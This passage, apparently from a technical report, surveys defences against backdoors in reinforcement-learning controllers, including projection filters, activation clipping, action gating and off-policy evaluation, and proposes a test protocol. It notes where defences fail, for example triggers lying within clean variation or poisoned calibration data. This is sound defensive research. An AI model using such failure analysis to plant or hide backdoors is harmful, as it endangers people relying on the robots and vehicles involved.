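$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\, \|\mu_\phi(s+\Delta) - \mu_{old}(s)\|^2 + \lambda\, \|\mu_\phi(s) - \mu_{old}(s)\|^2 \Big].$$

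The first term trains the policy to ignore the trigger, and the second, weighted by λ, serves the same purpose as BIRD's limit on clean behaviour. This resembles the cloning stage of PolicyCleanse, but uses the policy's own clean actions as the corrections.

The two-neuron network from earlier shows why this differs from fine-tuning on clean data. Its trigger neuron outputs 4 under the trigger and has an outgoing weight of −1, which turns the correct output of 2 into −2. On clean data, all of that neuron's gradients are zero. With the trigger added and a target of 2, the error is −4 and the gradient for the outgoing weight is −4 × 4 = −16. Training only this weight at a learning rate of 0.01 shrinks it by 16% per step. After 20 steps, the weight is about −0.03 and the triggered output is 1.88.

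An inexact copy of the trigger can also work, as long as it activates the trigger's neurons. At half the real strength (t = 0.5), the neuron outputs 1.5 and the same repair takes about 150 steps. At a fifth of the real strength, the neuron outputs zero and gets no gradient, so the backdoor survives no matter how long the training lasts.

There is some evidence of this tolerance in continuous control. Dai and colleagues randomly scaled each of the three trigger readings up or down by as much as 10%. Attack success stayed at 100% on Half-Cheetah, fell from 89.5% to 87% on Hopper, and fell from 98% to 78% on Walker2D. The researchers see this mainly as a danger, since the attacker needn't reproduce the trigger exactly. A defender's reconstructed trigger can also be off by a similar amount and still activate the backdoor.

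Nobody seems to have tested this kind of copying on a backdoored actor, with or without a neuron reset. If the firm has no candidate trigger, the first term of the objective drops out, leaving plain fine-tuning on clean data, which worked for Dai and colleagues but failed for Gong and colleagues. Copying also protects only the behaviour in the logs, so resetting 30 neurons in a small actor could leave gaps like those in Irfan and colleagues' retrained driving policy.

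## Can the signals be cleaned at run time, without changing the weights?

Pruning, resetting and retraining all change the policy's weights, and each can remove skills that never appear in the defender's logs. Activation sanitization leaves the weights unchanged and adds a filter that can correct the observation, the hidden-layer activations, or the action. Nearly all published methods correct observations, which doesn't require access to the policy's internals.

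### Keeping the directions in which clean observations vary

*Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proposes a filter for someone who has downloaded a policy and can't afford to train another, but can run it where nobody will show it the trigger. The clean observations collected this way usually vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. The filter discards the part of each observation that lies outside the directions in which clean observations vary a lot.

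1. Run the policy without the trigger and collect n observations, each a list of D numbers. Subtract the average observation from each.
2. Compute the covariance matrix $\Sigma_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j s_j s_j^\top$.
3. Find its eigenvectors u₁, …, u_D, which are perpendicular directions, and its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λ_D, which give the variance of the clean observations along each direction.
4. Keep the first d directions and form the projection $P = \sum_{i \le d} u_i u_i^\top$.
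5. While the policy runs, give it Ps instead of each observation s, and add the average back.

Suppose an observation consists of two joint angles and the body's speed, and a belt turns the joints together so that their angles are always equal. After subtracting the averages, every clean observation has the form (u, u, v), where u and v are unrelated and each has variance 1. The variance is 2 along the direction (1, 1, 0), 1 along (0, 0, 1) and zero along (1, −1, 0). With d = 2, the projection replaces both angles with their average and leaves the speed unchanged. The table shows the effect of adding a trigger to the clean observation (1, 1, 0.5).

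| Trigger added | Observation with trigger | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| (2, −2, 0) | (3, −1, 0.5) | (1, 1, 0.5) |
| (0, 0, 1.5) | (1, 1, 2) | (1, 1, 2) |
| (2, 0, 0) | (3, 1, 0.5) | (2, 2, 0.5) |

The projection removes the trigger that pushes the angles apart, because clean data never vary that way, but it doesn't affect the trigger that changes the speed. The trigger in the last row changes one angle without the other, much as Zhao and colleagues' trigger does with real sensor readings. The projection removes part of it and spreads the rest over both joints, so the policy acts as if both joints were at 2 when they are at 1. This may keep the backdoor from firing, but the observation is still wrong.

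### What the guarantee covers

Bharti and colleagues prove a bound on the return that the filtered policy can lose, under three main assumptions. The trigger must lie entirely outside the d directions that the clean data mainly use. The triggered observations must have a bounded average size B. The policy's action probabilities must not change faster than a rate L as the observation changes. For rewards between 0 and 1 and discount factor γ, the gap between the best possible return V* and the return V_f of the filtered policy under attack satisfies

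$$V^* - V_f \le \frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\sum_{i>d}\lambda_i} + \epsilon$$

with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the number of clean observations is at least

$$n \ge \frac{C\, d\, B^2 L^2 K^4 \lambda_1^2}{(\lambda_d - \lambda_{d+1})^2 (1-\gamma)^4 \epsilon^2}\left(D + \log\frac{2}{\delta}\right).$$

C is a constant and K measures how heavy the tails of the clean distribution are. The proof splits the loss into three parts. The square-root term comes from discarding some of the clean signal, and ε comes from estimating the directions from a finite sample. The third part, the trigger's contribution, is zero because the projection removes all of the trigger by assumption.

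The numbers are as discouraging as those for the pruning bound. With γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is 100, and the first term is 10,000 L times the square root of the discarded variance. To keep that term below 10 when L = 1, the discarded part of a clean observation must have a typical size below 0.001. With ε = 10, the factor 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²) in the sample requirement is a million, before multiplying by D and the other factors. In practice far fewer samples were enough, so the theorem is more useful for identifying which quantities matter than for deciding how much data to collect. For example, a small gap between λ_d and λ_{d+1} makes the clean directions hard to estimate.

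### Results on Atari games

Bharti and colleagues tested the filter on two games. In their version of Boxing, the observation was 32 bytes of the game's memory, and the attacker wrote the value 255 into a byte that is always zero in normal play. In Breakout, the observation was four stacked images, or 28,224 numbers, and the trigger was a 6×6 square in a corner. With the trigger present, the filtered policies recovered their clean performance using at most 24 clean samples in Boxing and roughly 30,000 in Breakout. The researchers kept every direction whose variance exceeded 10⁻¹⁰, which was about 24 directions in Boxing and 20,000 in Breakout. Keeping many more or many fewer reduced the score.

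A threshold that low discards only directions in which the clean data barely vary. Images and memory dumps have many such directions, but the 17 readings of Half-Cheetah probably all vary. If so, a defender would have to discard either directions that the robot uses or nothing.

Vyas and colleagues tested the same filter on Breakout with two triggers, a white square in the corner and a missing tile in the wall. The filter neutralised the white square. With the missing tile, the score did not improve however many clean samples they used, and it rose only slightly when they kept more than 25,000 directions. Their explanation is that the trigger lies inside the clean directions, because the ball eventually knocks out tiles all over the wall and changes to any one tile's pixels are therefore normal. Only the arrangement of tiles is abnormal, which a linear projection does not detect.

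Removing the trigger can also be expensive. In the BIRD paper, Chen and colleagues compared their reset method with the projection on four games.

| Game | Clean score, before and after projection | Triggered score, before and after projection |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 298 → 142 | 8 → 140 |
| Space Invaders | 610 → 238 | 19 → 325 |
| Qbert | 13,488 → 4,941 | 150 → 6,180 |
| Seaquest | 1,719 → 932 | 146 → 853 |

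After projection, the clean and triggered scores are close, so the trigger has lost most of its effect, but the policies have also lost about half or more of their skill. Chen and colleagues suspect that the projection distorts clean observations. Yu and colleagues found similar losses when they used the projection as a baseline for BehaviorGuard. In Breakout, it cut the score without the trigger from 445 to 212, and the score with the trigger was 221.

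Too few clean samples could explain why these results are so much worse than those of Bharti and colleagues. In a timing test, Yu and colleagues computed the projection from ten episodes of at most 2,000 steps. That is at most 20,000 observations, many of them nearly identical, and they can't define more than 20,000 directions. If the main comparison used the same amount, the filter would have removed directions the policy needs to play the game.

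The heavy computation criticized in several papers comes from the size of images. The filter needs on the order of D² multiplications per step, where D is the number of input values. That is about 800 million for Breakout and 289 for Half-Cheetah. Vyas and colleagues reported a run time of several days, longer than training the agent. For a robot with a few dozen sensors, the computation would be negligible.

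### When can a linear projection work?

*ORAN-DEFEND* applies the projection to controllers for mobile phone networks and measures where it stops working. Each observation contains eight network measurements over 20 time steps, or 160 numbers. The policy is a small Q-network that chooses between maintaining and degrading service quality. The filter keeps 20 of the 160 directions. It restored all of the return lost to four known attacks, and the length of the discarded part of the observation separated triggered from clean observations almost perfectly (AUC 0.98 to 1.00).

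This result is weaker than it looks. The experimenters built each trigger from a disturbance to the measurements and kept only the part outside the clean directions, so the projection was bound to remove it. The only open question was whether the policy could still act correctly on filtered observations, but the correct action in this task is always to maintain service. A filter that destroyed all the information would also score 100% if the policy chose that action. This may be why eight clean observations were enough in one test, although they can define at most eight of the 160 directions.

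The more informative test used the whole disturbance Δ instead of only the part outside the clean directions. For each attack the paper computes

$$\eta = \frac{\|(I-P)\Delta\|}{\|\Delta\|},$$

the length of the trigger's part outside the clean directions as a fraction of the whole trigger's length. For the three triggers in the three-reading example, η is 1, 0 and 0.71. The table also gives results for an autoencoder, a network trained on clean data to compress each observation and then reconstruct it.

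| Attack | η | Return recovered by projection | Return recovered by autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

Recovery falls as η falls. *ORAN-DEFEND* presents this as a limit of every linear projection, since any part of a trigger inside the clean directions passes through unchanged. Four attacks are too few to establish how high η must be. A middling η also leaves more of the trigger than the number suggests, because the parts inside and outside the clean directions are perpendicular. At an η of 67%, the part that passes through still has about 74% of the trigger's length. A defender can't compute η, because that requires the trigger.

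The calibration data also have to be clean. When the experimenters mixed 10% triggered observations into the sample used to define the directions, recovery from the full BadRL trigger fell from 99.9% to zero. A firm whose machine logs include an earlier attack could therefore build a filter that lets the trigger through.

The autoencoder's success suggests that nonlinear filters can catch triggers that a projection misses. But its mean squared error on clean data was 0.124 on readings scaled to a variance of 1, a typical error of about 0.35 standard deviations per reading. A controller with two actions can apparently tolerate that error, but in a robot controller it would produce wrong torques.

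### Why an observation error becomes an action error

Filtering s to Ps shifts a continuous policy's mean action μ(s) by μ(Ps) − μ(s) at every step, whether or not a trigger is present, because μ(s) changes with almost any change in s.

A direction with little variance can still matter to the controller. Suppose the belt in the three-reading example slips a little, so the two angles typically differ by 0.1, and the controller corrects this with a torque of four times the difference, typically 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. The slip accounts for only 0.17% of the total variance, so a defender who keeps two directions would discard it. The projection then sets the two angles equal, the torque becomes zero, and the belt keeps slipping.

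The guarantee covers discrete actions. For a Gaussian policy, it would weaken in the same way as the pruning bound, because the rate L grows without limit as the policy becomes deterministic.

Chen, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Recover Triggered States*, measured the gap between the two kinds of error on Hopper. Instead of projecting the observation, they trained a model on 50,000 clean steps to predict each state from the previous state and action. If the actual observation is too far from the prediction, the policy gets the prediction instead. They compared a model trained only to predict the state accurately with one that also had to make the policy take the right action:

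$$\min_\theta\; \|s_t - T_\theta(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\| + \|a_t - \pi(T_\theta(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}))\|.$$

The second model predicted states less accurately, but the policy acted much better on its predictions. For an agent taken early in training, the second model's average state error was 0.31, compared with 0.17 for the state-only model. Its action error was 0.08, compared with 0.35. The table gives average returns for that agent and for one taken later.

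| Trigger and defence | Earlier agent | Later agent |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 1,523 | 2,994 |
| One step in 20, no defence | 1,247 | 998 |
| One step in 20, state-only model | 1,526 | 2,214 |
| One step in 20, state-and-action model | 1,516 | 3,113 |
| Two steps in a row in every 20, no defence | 112 | 64 |
| Two steps in a row in every 20, state-only model | 113 | 679 |
| Two steps in a row in every 20, state-and-action model | 1,341 | 3,085 |

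This is one of the few repairs tested on a continuous robot controller, and it mostly works. It suits the firm with the logs better than BIRD does, because the model can learn from recorded steps (the experimenters added random noise to about 1% of the actions for variety). However, the experiments only covered bursts of at most two steps. In a longer burst, the model has to predict from its own earlier predictions and its errors compound, so BAFFLE's 20-step trigger would be a much harder test. A trigger that moves the observation by less than the detection threshold would also get through unchanged.

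### Could a defender clean the hidden activations instead?

Published filters for reinforcement learning mostly work on observations or actions. *ORAN-DEFEND* projects the input, as do Bharti and colleagues. Vyas and colleagues used hidden activations to detect a trigger in the lava-crossing task but didn't correct the activations. No published study appears to clip or project the hidden activations of a backdoored actor.

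The nearest work concerns large robot policies that read camera images. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Betrays*, divide the image into patches and look at the hidden signal that the vision network produces for each one. From successful clean episodes they estimate the mean m and covariance Σ of these signals, and they flag a patch with signal b if

$$(b-m)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (b-m) > \tau.$$

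Bera, a method from Li, Fu and colleagues, counts a flagged image patch as part of a trigger only if it also gets unusual attention in the network's deeper layers. It then masks the patch, redraws that part of the image with a separate decoder, and gives the new image to the unchanged policy. Bera therefore uses the network's hidden signals to locate the trigger, but corrects the image rather than the signals. Li, Fu and colleagues report that this lowers attack success on physical robots and keeps normal performance. *TrustVLA* (2026) also finds the region of the image that drives the bad action and paints over it. Both methods rely on the trigger occupying a compact region, and a list of joint speeds has no such region.

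In a small actor, clipping would be the simplest way to clean activations. The defender records the lowest value l_i and the highest value u_i of each neuron on clean states, and at run time replaces the activation h_i with

$$\tilde h_i = \min(\max(h_i,\, l_i),\, u_i).$$

In the earlier two-neuron network, the trigger neuron is always zero on clean data, so clipping holds it at zero and has the same effect as pruning it. Clipping and pruning differ when one neuron serves both the task and the trigger. The earlier example of such a neuron was max(0, x − 3t), with an outgoing weight of 2. Suppose x lies between 0.5 and 1.5 in the clean data. At x = 1 the clean output is 2, and the trigger reduces it to 0. Clipping raises the neuron's activation from 0 to 0.5, which brings the output back to 1. Pruning the neuron would have destroyed the policy's performance on the task. Clipping also works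 for tanh neurons, and it does not change the policy's actions on the recorded states.

Like pruning, clipping can fail when the recorded states are incomplete. If the logs contain no stumbles, the stumble-recovery neuron's range is zero to zero, so clipping holds it at zero when the robot stumbles. Tighter limits block more triggers but disturb normal behaviour. With limits at the 2nd and 98th percentiles, which worked best in Vyas and colleagues' detector, clipping would alter about 4% of activations on clean states. That is about 20 neurons per step in an actor with two layers of 256, and each altered neuron can shift the torques.

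Projection would work on a hidden layer in the same way as on the observation. If U holds the main directions of clean variation in the last hidden layer and h̄ is the average activation, the filter replaces h with h̄ + UUᵀ(h − h̄). Since the mean action is a weighted sum of these activations, the filter is equivalent to a single edit of the last layer that replaces the outgoing weights w with UUᵀw and adjusts the constant. Holding one neuron at its clean average is a special case, in which the discarded direction is that neuron's axis. A projection can also discard a pattern spread over many neurons without deleting any of them, which could help with the mixed neurons that Dai and colleagues seem to have found.

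Hidden layers may separate triggers better than observations do. A backdoored policy has to produce a different action when the trigger is present, so the trigger has to change the last hidden layer, even when every sensor reading is normal. The success of the lava-crossing detector fits this. But the change may lie along directions that the task also uses, in which case a projection on the hidden layer fails as it did with the missing tile.

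### Correcting the action

BehaviorGuard, the method of Yu and colleagues, ignores the trigger and checks the policy's output. From clean runs it records the average probability μ_k of each action k and its standard deviation σ_k. At each step it measures how many standard deviations the current probability p_k of each of the K actions is from its average, and combines these distances z_k into a drift score (leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero):

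$$z_k = (p_k - \mu_k)/\sigma_k, \qquad \text{drift} = \tfrac12\,(z_1^2 + z_2^2 + \dots + z_K^2).$$

A step counts as abnormal if its score is above the 95th percentile of clean scores. After five abnormal steps in a row, BehaviorGuard replaces the policy's action with a reference action, with probability one half at each step. The reference is the most common action at the same time step in clean runs. The table gives scores for Atari games and win rates for contests between simulated ants or humanoids.

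| Task | No trigger | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 33 | 518 |
| Space Invaders | 722 | 114 | 783 |
| Seaquest | 1,663 | 141 | 1,656 |
| Pong | 16.9 | 2.1 | 18.2 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 48.7% | 18.3% | 47.8% |
| Sumo-Humans | 33.0% | 15.9% | 36.6% |
| Run-To-Goal-Ants | 49.9% | 18.8% | 49.7% |

The filter didn't reduce clean performance, but it increased the time needed to play 1,000 episodes from 13.75 to 16.22 minutes. It also did better than BIRD and SHINE against attacks that keep the poisoned rewards within normal bounds, which makes a trigger harder to reconstruct.

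Some of these results are hard to explain. While a trigger lasts, about half of the executed actions still come from the policy, which the attacker controls. The other half come from a list indexed by time, regardless of where the ball is. Yet in Breakout the defended agent under attack scored higher than the undefended agent without a trigger. Yu and colleagues attribute scores above the clean level to a regularisation effect. The games may also unfold so similarly from one episode to the next that replaying common actions is a decent strategy, which would not be true for a machine in a changing environment.

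The formula doesn't apply directly to robots because a Gaussian policy has no finite list of action probabilities. Yu and colleagues leave continuous-action policies to future work, but they report results for the ant and humanoid contests, which they describe as a continuous-action setting. Their algorithm for those contests takes a list of action probabilities as input.

Scoring each torque by its distance from its clean average is a poor substitute, because a normal gait covers most of the torque range. If a clean torque swings smoothly between −1 and 1, its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 0.71. An attacker who forces it to 1 gets a score of ½ × (1/0.71)² ≈ 1, which the clean controller also reaches in every stride, and an attacker who forces it to 0 gets the lowest possible score. A useful score would have to compare the torque with the normal torque for the current state,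 so the defender would need a clean model of the policy's behaviour and an observation that the attacker hasn't altered.

The replacement actions would be worse for a robot. In the earlier example, a pole's lean grows by 5% per step unless the controller responds. Recorded actions can't respond to the pole's actual lean, so a difference of 0.01 from the recorded run grows to about 1.3 after 100 steps. The five-step delay is also a problem. The later Hopper agent in *Recover Triggered States* lost two-thirds of its return to a trigger that appeared for one step in 20, and a gate that waits for five abnormal steps in a row would probably never have opened.

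### A flagged step still needs an action

A classifier can refuse to answer when it suspects a trigger, but a controller must send the motors a command at every step. Many detectors don't provide a replacement action. *PolicyGuard*, for example, fits a statistical model to clean runs and flags any state and action about which the model is very uncertain. Its average AUC is about 0.86, including on contests with continuous actions. It also works when the attacker uses no hidden neurons and instead adds a second program that takes over when the trigger appears. Pruning would not remove that kind of backdoor.

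*PolicyGuard* caught 75% to 80% of the triggered steps and wrongly flagged about 10% of the clean ones when tested against a recent attack on Pong and Breakout. With the same false-alarm rate, a robot that walks for 1,000 steps without an attack would need about 100 fallback actions. The fallback therefore has to be good enough for routine use, and about 20% to 25% of the attacker's actions would still reach the motors.

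Vyas and colleagues suggest handing control to a human operator, as in a car. This may work if the machine can slow down first, but a person can't supply six joint torques many times a second. Repeating the last action or cutting the power would make a walking robot fall. In *Recover Triggered States*, the policy itself acts on a corrected observation, so no second controller is needed, but the method has only bridged gaps of two steps.

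A simple controller that the firm built itself to lower the robot to the ground or steer the car to the roadside would be easier to trust. It would need to work from any posture in which an alarm might go off, use sensor readings that the trigger hasn't corrupted, and stay safe for as long as the trigger lasts. An attacker who can leave a sticker on a sign could keep the machine in its fallback mode indefinitely, so the attack would no longer cause a crash but could still stop the machine from working.

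## How can a defender who never sees the trigger tell whether the repair worked?

The researchers who tested these repairs could switch on the trigger, but a firm that has logs and not the trigger can't. The firm can check whether the repaired controller still does its job and compare it with controllers that never had a backdoor. Neither check measures how the controller responds to the trigger, but the firm has little other evidence for deciding how many neurons to prune.

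### Stopping when clean return falls

Fine-pruning stops removing neurons once clean performance drops by a set amount. When the same neurons serve both the task and the backdoor, clean performance suffers before the backdoor does, so pruning stops too early.

A single bad setting can also end the search for a pruning ratio too early. In *When the World Lies*, adversarial neuron pruning lowered Walker's clean return much more at a 10% ratio than at 20%. A defender who raised the ratio in steps and stopped at the first large drop would never have tried 20%, which worked best.

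The rule can also stop too late. Once the trigger's neurons are gone, further pruning only reduces the policy's skill, but the rule continues until the return falls. The policy may lose its ability to recover from a stumble without any change in its return in ordinary episodes. When the return does fall, it can fall steeply, as it did for the pruned manipulation policy. A steady return doesn't mean the repair worked either, since fine-pruning left both Walker's return and its backdoor almost unchanged.

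Measuring a small drop in return also takes many episodes. Suppose the return has a standard deviation of 20% of its mean, and the firm knows the original controller's average from long logs. After 20 episodes with the pruned controller, the standard error of its average return is about 4.5%, so the firm can't distinguish a 4% loss from chance variation. Reducing the error to 1% takes about 400 episodes for each pruning ratio the firm tries.

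### Clean policies pruned in the same way

The firm could train several reference policies of the same shape as the suspect, using behavioural cloning on its own clean logs, and prune each one by the same rule. This would show how much pruning an ordinary policy of that size tolerates, so the firm could fix the pruning ratio in advance instead of choosing it from the suspect's own noisy curve.

References also help when the firm tries a candidate trigger on logged states. Even a clean policy's action changes a little in this test, so the references show how much change is normal, and a suspect whose action moves much further deserves attention. This is the only check here that tests for the trigger, and it works only if the firm happens to try something close to the real one.

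A defender can't confidently judge a suspect model by comparing it with only a handful of clean reference models. With seven references, a clean suspect would still be the most extreme of the eight models about one time in eight. Reducing that to one in twenty takes 19 references. Riaño and colleagues compared four poisoned world models with seven clean ones, using clean data to measure how well each reconstructed and predicted images. Three of the poisoned models fell within the normal range on every measure. The fourth stood out, apparently because that poisoning run had gone badly.

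If a cloned policy is good enough to serve as a fair reference for the suspect policy, the defender might as well deploy the clone instead. References are therefore most useful when the clones are too weak to deploy, but weak clones may respond to pruning differently from the suspect policy. No published study appears to have pruned clean reference policies alongside a backdoored one in a control task, or to have tested a rule for choosing the pruning ratio without the trigger.

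### Estimating clean return from logs

Without a simulator, the firm can try off-policy evaluation, which estimates the pruned controller's return from logs collected by the original controller. The logs need to contain rewards, or enough information to compute them.

The oldest method is importance sampling. It reweights each logged episode by how much more or less likely the pruned policy π_p was to produce it than the original π:

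$$\hat J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_p(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}{\pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}\right) R_i,$$

where R_i is the return of episode i. The estimate is right on average, but its variance can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. For a Gaussian policy whose mean action shifts by Δ at every step, the average squared weight is exp(TΔ²/σ²), and n logged episodes are worth roughly n divided by that number. With σ = 0.1 and 1,000 steps, a shift of 0.005 makes 100 episodes worth about eight. A shift of 0.01 divides their worth by 22,000. If the machine always executed the mean action, the method fails completely, because the pruned policy would almost never choose exactly the logged action.

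Two other approaches avoid the long product. Fitted Q evaluation trains a network Q(s, a) on the logged steps to match the reward plus the discounted value of the action the pruned policy would take next, then averages Q over starting states. Model-based evaluation trains a model to predict the next state and runs the pruned policy inside it. Both must extrapolate when the pruned policy reaches states that aren't in the log, as the weakened pole controller did when it let the pole fall.

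Both approaches also have their own settings, such as network size and learning rate, that the defender must tune without knowing the true return. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem. They also found that fitted Q evaluation often diverges on policies trained with CQL, one of the offline algorithms that researchers have poisoned with BAFFLE.

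Choosing the value estimates with the smallest squared one-step errors on held-out data can pick the wrong ones. Suppose a state leads, with equal chance, to an ending worth 0 or an ending worth 10, so its true value is 5. With the true values, the one-step error is 5 or −5 at the first step and 0 at the second, and the squared errors sum to 25 per episode. A wrong candidate that also values the state at 5 but values the endings at 2.5 and 7.5 has errors of size 2.5 at both steps. Its squared errors sum to 12.5, so this check would select it over the true values.

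van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, avoid this by testing candidates against each other in pairs. They also show that the version of an earlier selector that Liu, Zhao and colleagues used in their experiments can do badly when candidates differ mainly in rare states that the held-out data miss. Pruning that removes an emergency skill would create just that kind of difference.

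*STITCH-OPE* (Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2025) measured how well such methods use recorded data to rank ten policies for simulated robots, which differed widely in skill. The paper's own method generates short stretches of movement with a diffusion model and joins them together. In each cell, the first number is the rank correlation with the true order (1 is perfect, 0 is no relation). The second is the normalised return lost by choosing the method's top-ranked policy instead of the best one.

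| Method | Hopper | Walker2D | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.17 / 0.34 | 0.41 / 0.23 | −0.03 / 0.36 |
| Importance sampling | −0.06 / 0.13 | 0.51 / 0.09 | 0.57 / 0.03 |
| Doubly robust (combines the two) | 0.69 / 0.05 | 0.50 / 0.12 | −0.48 / 0.37 |
| Density ratio (reweights states, not episodes) | −0.09 / 0.27 | 0.42 / 0.11 | 0.80 / <0.01 |
| Learned model | 0.52 / 0.04 | 0.65 / 0.05 | 0.32 / 0.32 |
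| STITCH-OPE | 0.76 / 0.11 | 0.63 / <0.01 | 0.87 / 0.08 |

Four of the five older methods had a correlation near or below zero on at least one robot, and a defender wouldn't know which robot her own resembles. Every method's error also grew with episode length. On Hopper, STITCH-OPE's error at 1,000 steps was larger than fitted Q evaluation's at 128 steps.

Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025) report similar trouble in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Across ten tasks of choosing training settings, estimates from fitted Q evaluation correlated strongly and significantly with true return in four, and those from importance sampling and the doubly robust method in one each. Their own approach runs the policy in an ensemble of learned models and takes the median return. Its estimates were off by an average of 120 on Half-Cheetah and 70 on Hopper, compared with 470 and 550 for fitted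 Q evaluation. A wide spread across the ensemble also indicates that there is too little data. However, they collected their data to cover a broad range of behaviour, and the logs of one competent machine cover a much narrower range.

The defender's problem is easier than Goli and colleagues' because the logs come from the unpruned version of the same controller. But versions pruned by 10% and 15% may differ in return by only a few per cent, much less than their policies did, which makes them harder to tell apart. Off-policy evaluation could probably reject a badly damaged controller, but I wouldn't expect it to choose between neighbouring pruning ratios. It also estimates only clean return, because the logs don't contain the trigger.

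### Patterns that are not the trigger

Even if the firm recovers the trigger and finds that the repaired policy ignores it, the backdoor could still be there. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) tested this on image classifiers in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*. They repaired backdoored ResNet-18 networks with two methods. BAN retrains the network while disturbing its neurons, and NAD is attention distillation, this time with a teacher trained on clean data. They then measured how often the original trigger still worked and how often other patterns, unlike the trigger, produced the attacker's class. The figures are percentages on CIFAR-10, where chance is about 10%.

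| Original trigger | After BAN: trigger | After BAN: other patterns | After NAD: trigger | After NAD: other patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patch | 11.7 | 80.9 | 8.9 | 63.4 |
| Slight warping | 8.6 | 82.0 | 10.4 | 68.1 |
| Faint blended picture | 9.4 | 87.5 | 7.9 | 79.1 |
| Different pattern for each image | 21.1 | 74.2 | 10.4 | 85.0 |

Anyone who tested only the original trigger would have called nearly all of these repairs successful. Retraining on the real trigger with correct labels similarly reduced its success rate to near chance for most attacks, but other patterns often still worked. Abad and colleagues also retrained networks against the new patterns, but for three of the four attacks on CIFAR-10, freshly made patterns still worked 95% to 99% of the time. They argue that this happens because poisoned training creates a region of the network's internal signals that leads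 to the attacker's class, and that many different inputs can reach it.

Abad and colleagues don't report how often their patterns push clean models into the chosen class, which would serve as a control. Small changes tailored to one image can do this even to a classifier with no backdoor, so some of the 63% to 87% may reflect ordinary fragility that no backdoor repair would remove.

For the result to carry over to a policy, several things would have to hold:

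- One fixed pattern would have to work across many states. Abad and colleagues made theirs separately for each image and each network, and an attacker with a sticker can't redesign it at every step.
- The pattern would have to move the actions of a repaired policy much more than those of a clean policy given the same repair.
- The observations would need room for other patterns. Their images have 3,072 input values or more, which the network compresses to 512 internal features, so many inputs end up in the same place. Half-Cheetah has 17 readings feeding 256 neurons.

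The last condition makes camera-based controllers more worrying. Dai and colleagues' attack on simulated robots still worked after small changes to its trigger, but none of those changes amounted to a new pattern.

### A test protocol for researchers who know the trigger

Researchers who planted the backdoor can measure what the defender can't. No published study meets all of the following requirements for a convincing test of pruning on a policy.

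1. Report clean and triggered return after each repair, beside the triggered return of a clean policy. Riaño and colleagues report both returns for Walker, and so do Chen and colleagues for BIRD. For their pruned models, Dai and colleagues give clean return and attack success, which doesn't settle whether the robots could walk with the trigger present.

2. Measure the attacker's action separately from task failure, joint by joint. When Riaño and colleagues trained an actor to run in a world model poisoned for walking, the average cosine with the attacker's action was only 0.33, which looks like a weak attack. In fact four of the six joints followed the attacker's target and the other two went almost fully the opposite way, and the return fell from 445 to 40. Their repair results give only the cosine and the share of hijacked steps.

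3. Show the same trigger to a clean model that has gone through the same repair. Riaño and colleagues did this for fine-tuning but not for pruning, so the large drop in Walker's clean return at 10% could reflect what this kind of pruning does to any Walker model.

4. Repeat the whole process, from poisoning to repair, with several random seeds. Chen and colleagues repaired five policies per task. Dai and colleagues used one seed, and Riaño and colleagues give a spread for their attacks but none for their repairs.

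5. Plot whole pruning curves. What matters to a defender is the width of the range in which the trigger has stopped working and the skill remains. If the backdoor goes at 15% and skill holds until 60%, almost any guess will do, but a range from 18% to 22% is no use to someone choosing blind. Dai and colleagues tested five ratios, up to 20%. Riaño and colleagues tried a fuller range for adversarial neuron pruning but only 10% for fine-pruning.

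6. Include tasks that need different amounts of precision. Riaño and colleagues attacked eight tasks, among them pushing an object into place and handling a block, but tested repairs on only two, reaching and walking. None of the backdoor repairs covered here was tested on a tight insertion.

7. Try patterns other than the training trigger, on the repaired policy and on a clean one. Riaño and colleagues tested four kinds of trigger, including a change of body colour and a blue tint, but they poisoned a new model for each. Their result therefore doesn't show whether several patterns can set off one backdoor.
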